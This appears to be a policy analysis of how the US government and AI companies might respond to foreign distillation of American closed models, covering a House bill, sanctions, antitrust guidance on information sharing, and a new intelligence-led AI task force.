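Congress has considered a stronger response. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15, 2026. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0.

The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had extracted abilities from American closed models, whose weights the developers keep secret. Officials would also have to identify the networks that supplied fraudulent accounts and any foreign governments that helped. Congress would get a report 30 days later, followed by annual updates for three years. The bill also calls for a diplomatic strategy, published best practices and a voluntary, confidential way for companies to share information with the government.

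The government would have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" naming the organisations identified. A committee led by the Commerce Department would have to vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president would be allowed, but not required, to freeze their American property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual legal basis for sanctions.

Just Security defends this discretion. If sanctions were mandatory, the president could not offer to withhold them in return for an end to the campaigns, and the Chinese companies would have less reason to bargain. This argument makes sense if the companies believe he might impose sanctions. In April, Chan doubted that Trump would want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing, and later summits and trade negotiations will give him the same reason to avoid sanctions.

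Officials could still avoid imposing mandatory sanctions by never formally identifying a culprit. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which IAPS suggested using, has this weakness. It requires sanctions on foreigners who commit significant theft of trade secrets, but only after the president identifies them in a report. It also may not apply, because distilled answers are probably not trade secrets. The bill's most valuable parts may therefore be the required assessment and public list, which would make the government regularly state its findings about each company even if it punished no one.

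They would also help address the secrecy around Entity List decisions, which often rest on classified evidence. Under the bill, officials would have to publish conclusions based on some of that evidence, but could still give Congress the details in secret. The House committees did something similar in November, when they published their report with a classified annex.

The Entity List is less certain to deter distillation. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on it since January 2025 for unrelated reasons, but the agencies allege that it later distilled American models on a large scale. A company that gets access through false accounts does not apply for an export licence. Listing can still make chips and business partners harder to find, but Z.AI's example suggests that listing alone would not end the campaigns.

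Supporters also oversell the bill a little. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours a tough policy on China, says the bill would close a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. But a distilled model also needs training, so a laboratory still needs chips, though perhaps fewer.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports the bill's aims, wants Congress to fix four shortcomings first. One is the definition of extraction, which the center considers too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. AI companies write those terms, so a company could partly decide whom the government treats as an attacker by adding a clause to its customer agreement. A definition based on fraudulent accounts and large-scale extraction would fit the accusations better.

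The bill appears not to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, an article in a student magazine was still urging Congress to pass it (Hansen (2026), *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). Just Security wrote in the spring that Congress might add it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which nearly always passes. By October 15, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). There appears to be no public confirmation that either version includes the theft act.

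### Rivals sharing information

A distiller whom Anthropic blocks can quickly move to OpenAI or Google. The companies could stop this more easily if they shared information about suspicious payment cards, internet addresses and patterns of questions. They can already do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) aimed to raise awareness of the problem without discouraging authorised distillation.

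Antitrust law makes the companies cautious about sharing information, because competitors who do so may be fixing prices or agreeing to shut someone out. If three AI companies cut off the same innocent customer in one week, the customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept narrow sharing for security, since they would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But a company's lawyers would have to judge each case, and Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the rules was limiting what the companies shared.

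The solution Just Security proposes has worked before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress then protected such sharing in a 2015 law. That law may not cover distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service. Distillers who create thousands of fake customers do more than violate those terms, but companies would prefer not to test this in court. A short statement from the two agencies would remove much of the doubt with little downside, provided it covered security data and clearly excluded prices and product plans.

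### Cloud providers and other bystanders

Some distillation requests pass through cloud companies and other intermediaries that resell access to AI models. If the government put DeepSeek or Moonshot on the Entity List, these businesses would have to check more carefully whether a customer was secretly working for either lab. The checks would be a burden, especially for small resellers, and industry groups have complained about this. But exempting the intermediaries would leave open a route that distillers already use.

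Financial sanctions would affect even more companies. Many American products use Chinese models whose weights anyone may download, and the House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, about their use of such models. A company that pays a sanctioned developer for support or a commercial licence might have to stop. Just Security recommends giving companies time to end existing contracts and issuing general licences, which allow a whole class of transactions without separate applications. Sanctions aimed first at the account resellers would hurt fewer bystanders, though resellers can easily reappear under new names.

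### Protecting a company the government is fighting

All six Chinese companies named in the September advisory allegedly distilled Anthropic's Claude. The NSA co-wrote the advisory. It is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and won an appeals court ruling seventeen days later.

The designation restricts what the Pentagon buys and does not prevent the government from warning Anthropic about thieves. The White House also took the company's side against Moonshot in July despite the dispute. Trust is a harder problem, because a company has to show investigators its customer records and its weaknesses to get useful help. A company that is suing the government will want its lawyers to read everything first. The bill's confidential channel would help somewhat if companies believed officials would not use the information against them elsewhere.

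Companies usually get clearance to hold secret information because they have classified contracts. A company that lost those contracts might also eventually find it harder to receive detailed warnings, although the government can sponsor clearances in other ways. There is no public evidence that this has happened to Anthropic.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must go further and treat the security of frontier AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. They have a good point, because a company doesn't suffer all the harm if a hostile state steals its model. But a government that takes responsibility for a laboratory's security will also want a say in whom the laboratory hires and how it works, and a company that has just fought the Pentagon over conditions of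 use is unlikely to welcome that.

### Jay Clayton's two jobs

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the official best placed to resolve some of these problems. A former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he took office on August 3, 2026, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). On October 4, Trump made him head of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) described the job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for an intelligence chief.

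Clayton oversees the agencies that collect intelligence about theft and is legally responsible for protecting their sources. If the CIA and the FBI disagreed about how much to tell a laboratory, he could help settle the matter. The task force also gives him regular contact with AI companies. He leads it with two other officials and the FTC chairman, who could help provide the antitrust guidance.

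Little so far suggests that the task force is mainly about theft. Trump did not say what powers it would have when he announced it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). By mid-October it was focusing on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly (Gold, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, 2026). The task force told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

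This could make Clayton's other job harder. A company that discovers a theft has often made a mistake, such as giving an employee too much access or ignoring an alarm. It may hesitate to tell an official who is also looking for companies to hold responsible. Clayton could reduce that hesitation by promising that the task force won't use a prompt report of foreign theft against the company that made it. Regulators sometimes offer similar leniency to firms that report their own violations, and Clayton knows how these arrangements work because he used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force's 120 days end in February 2027.
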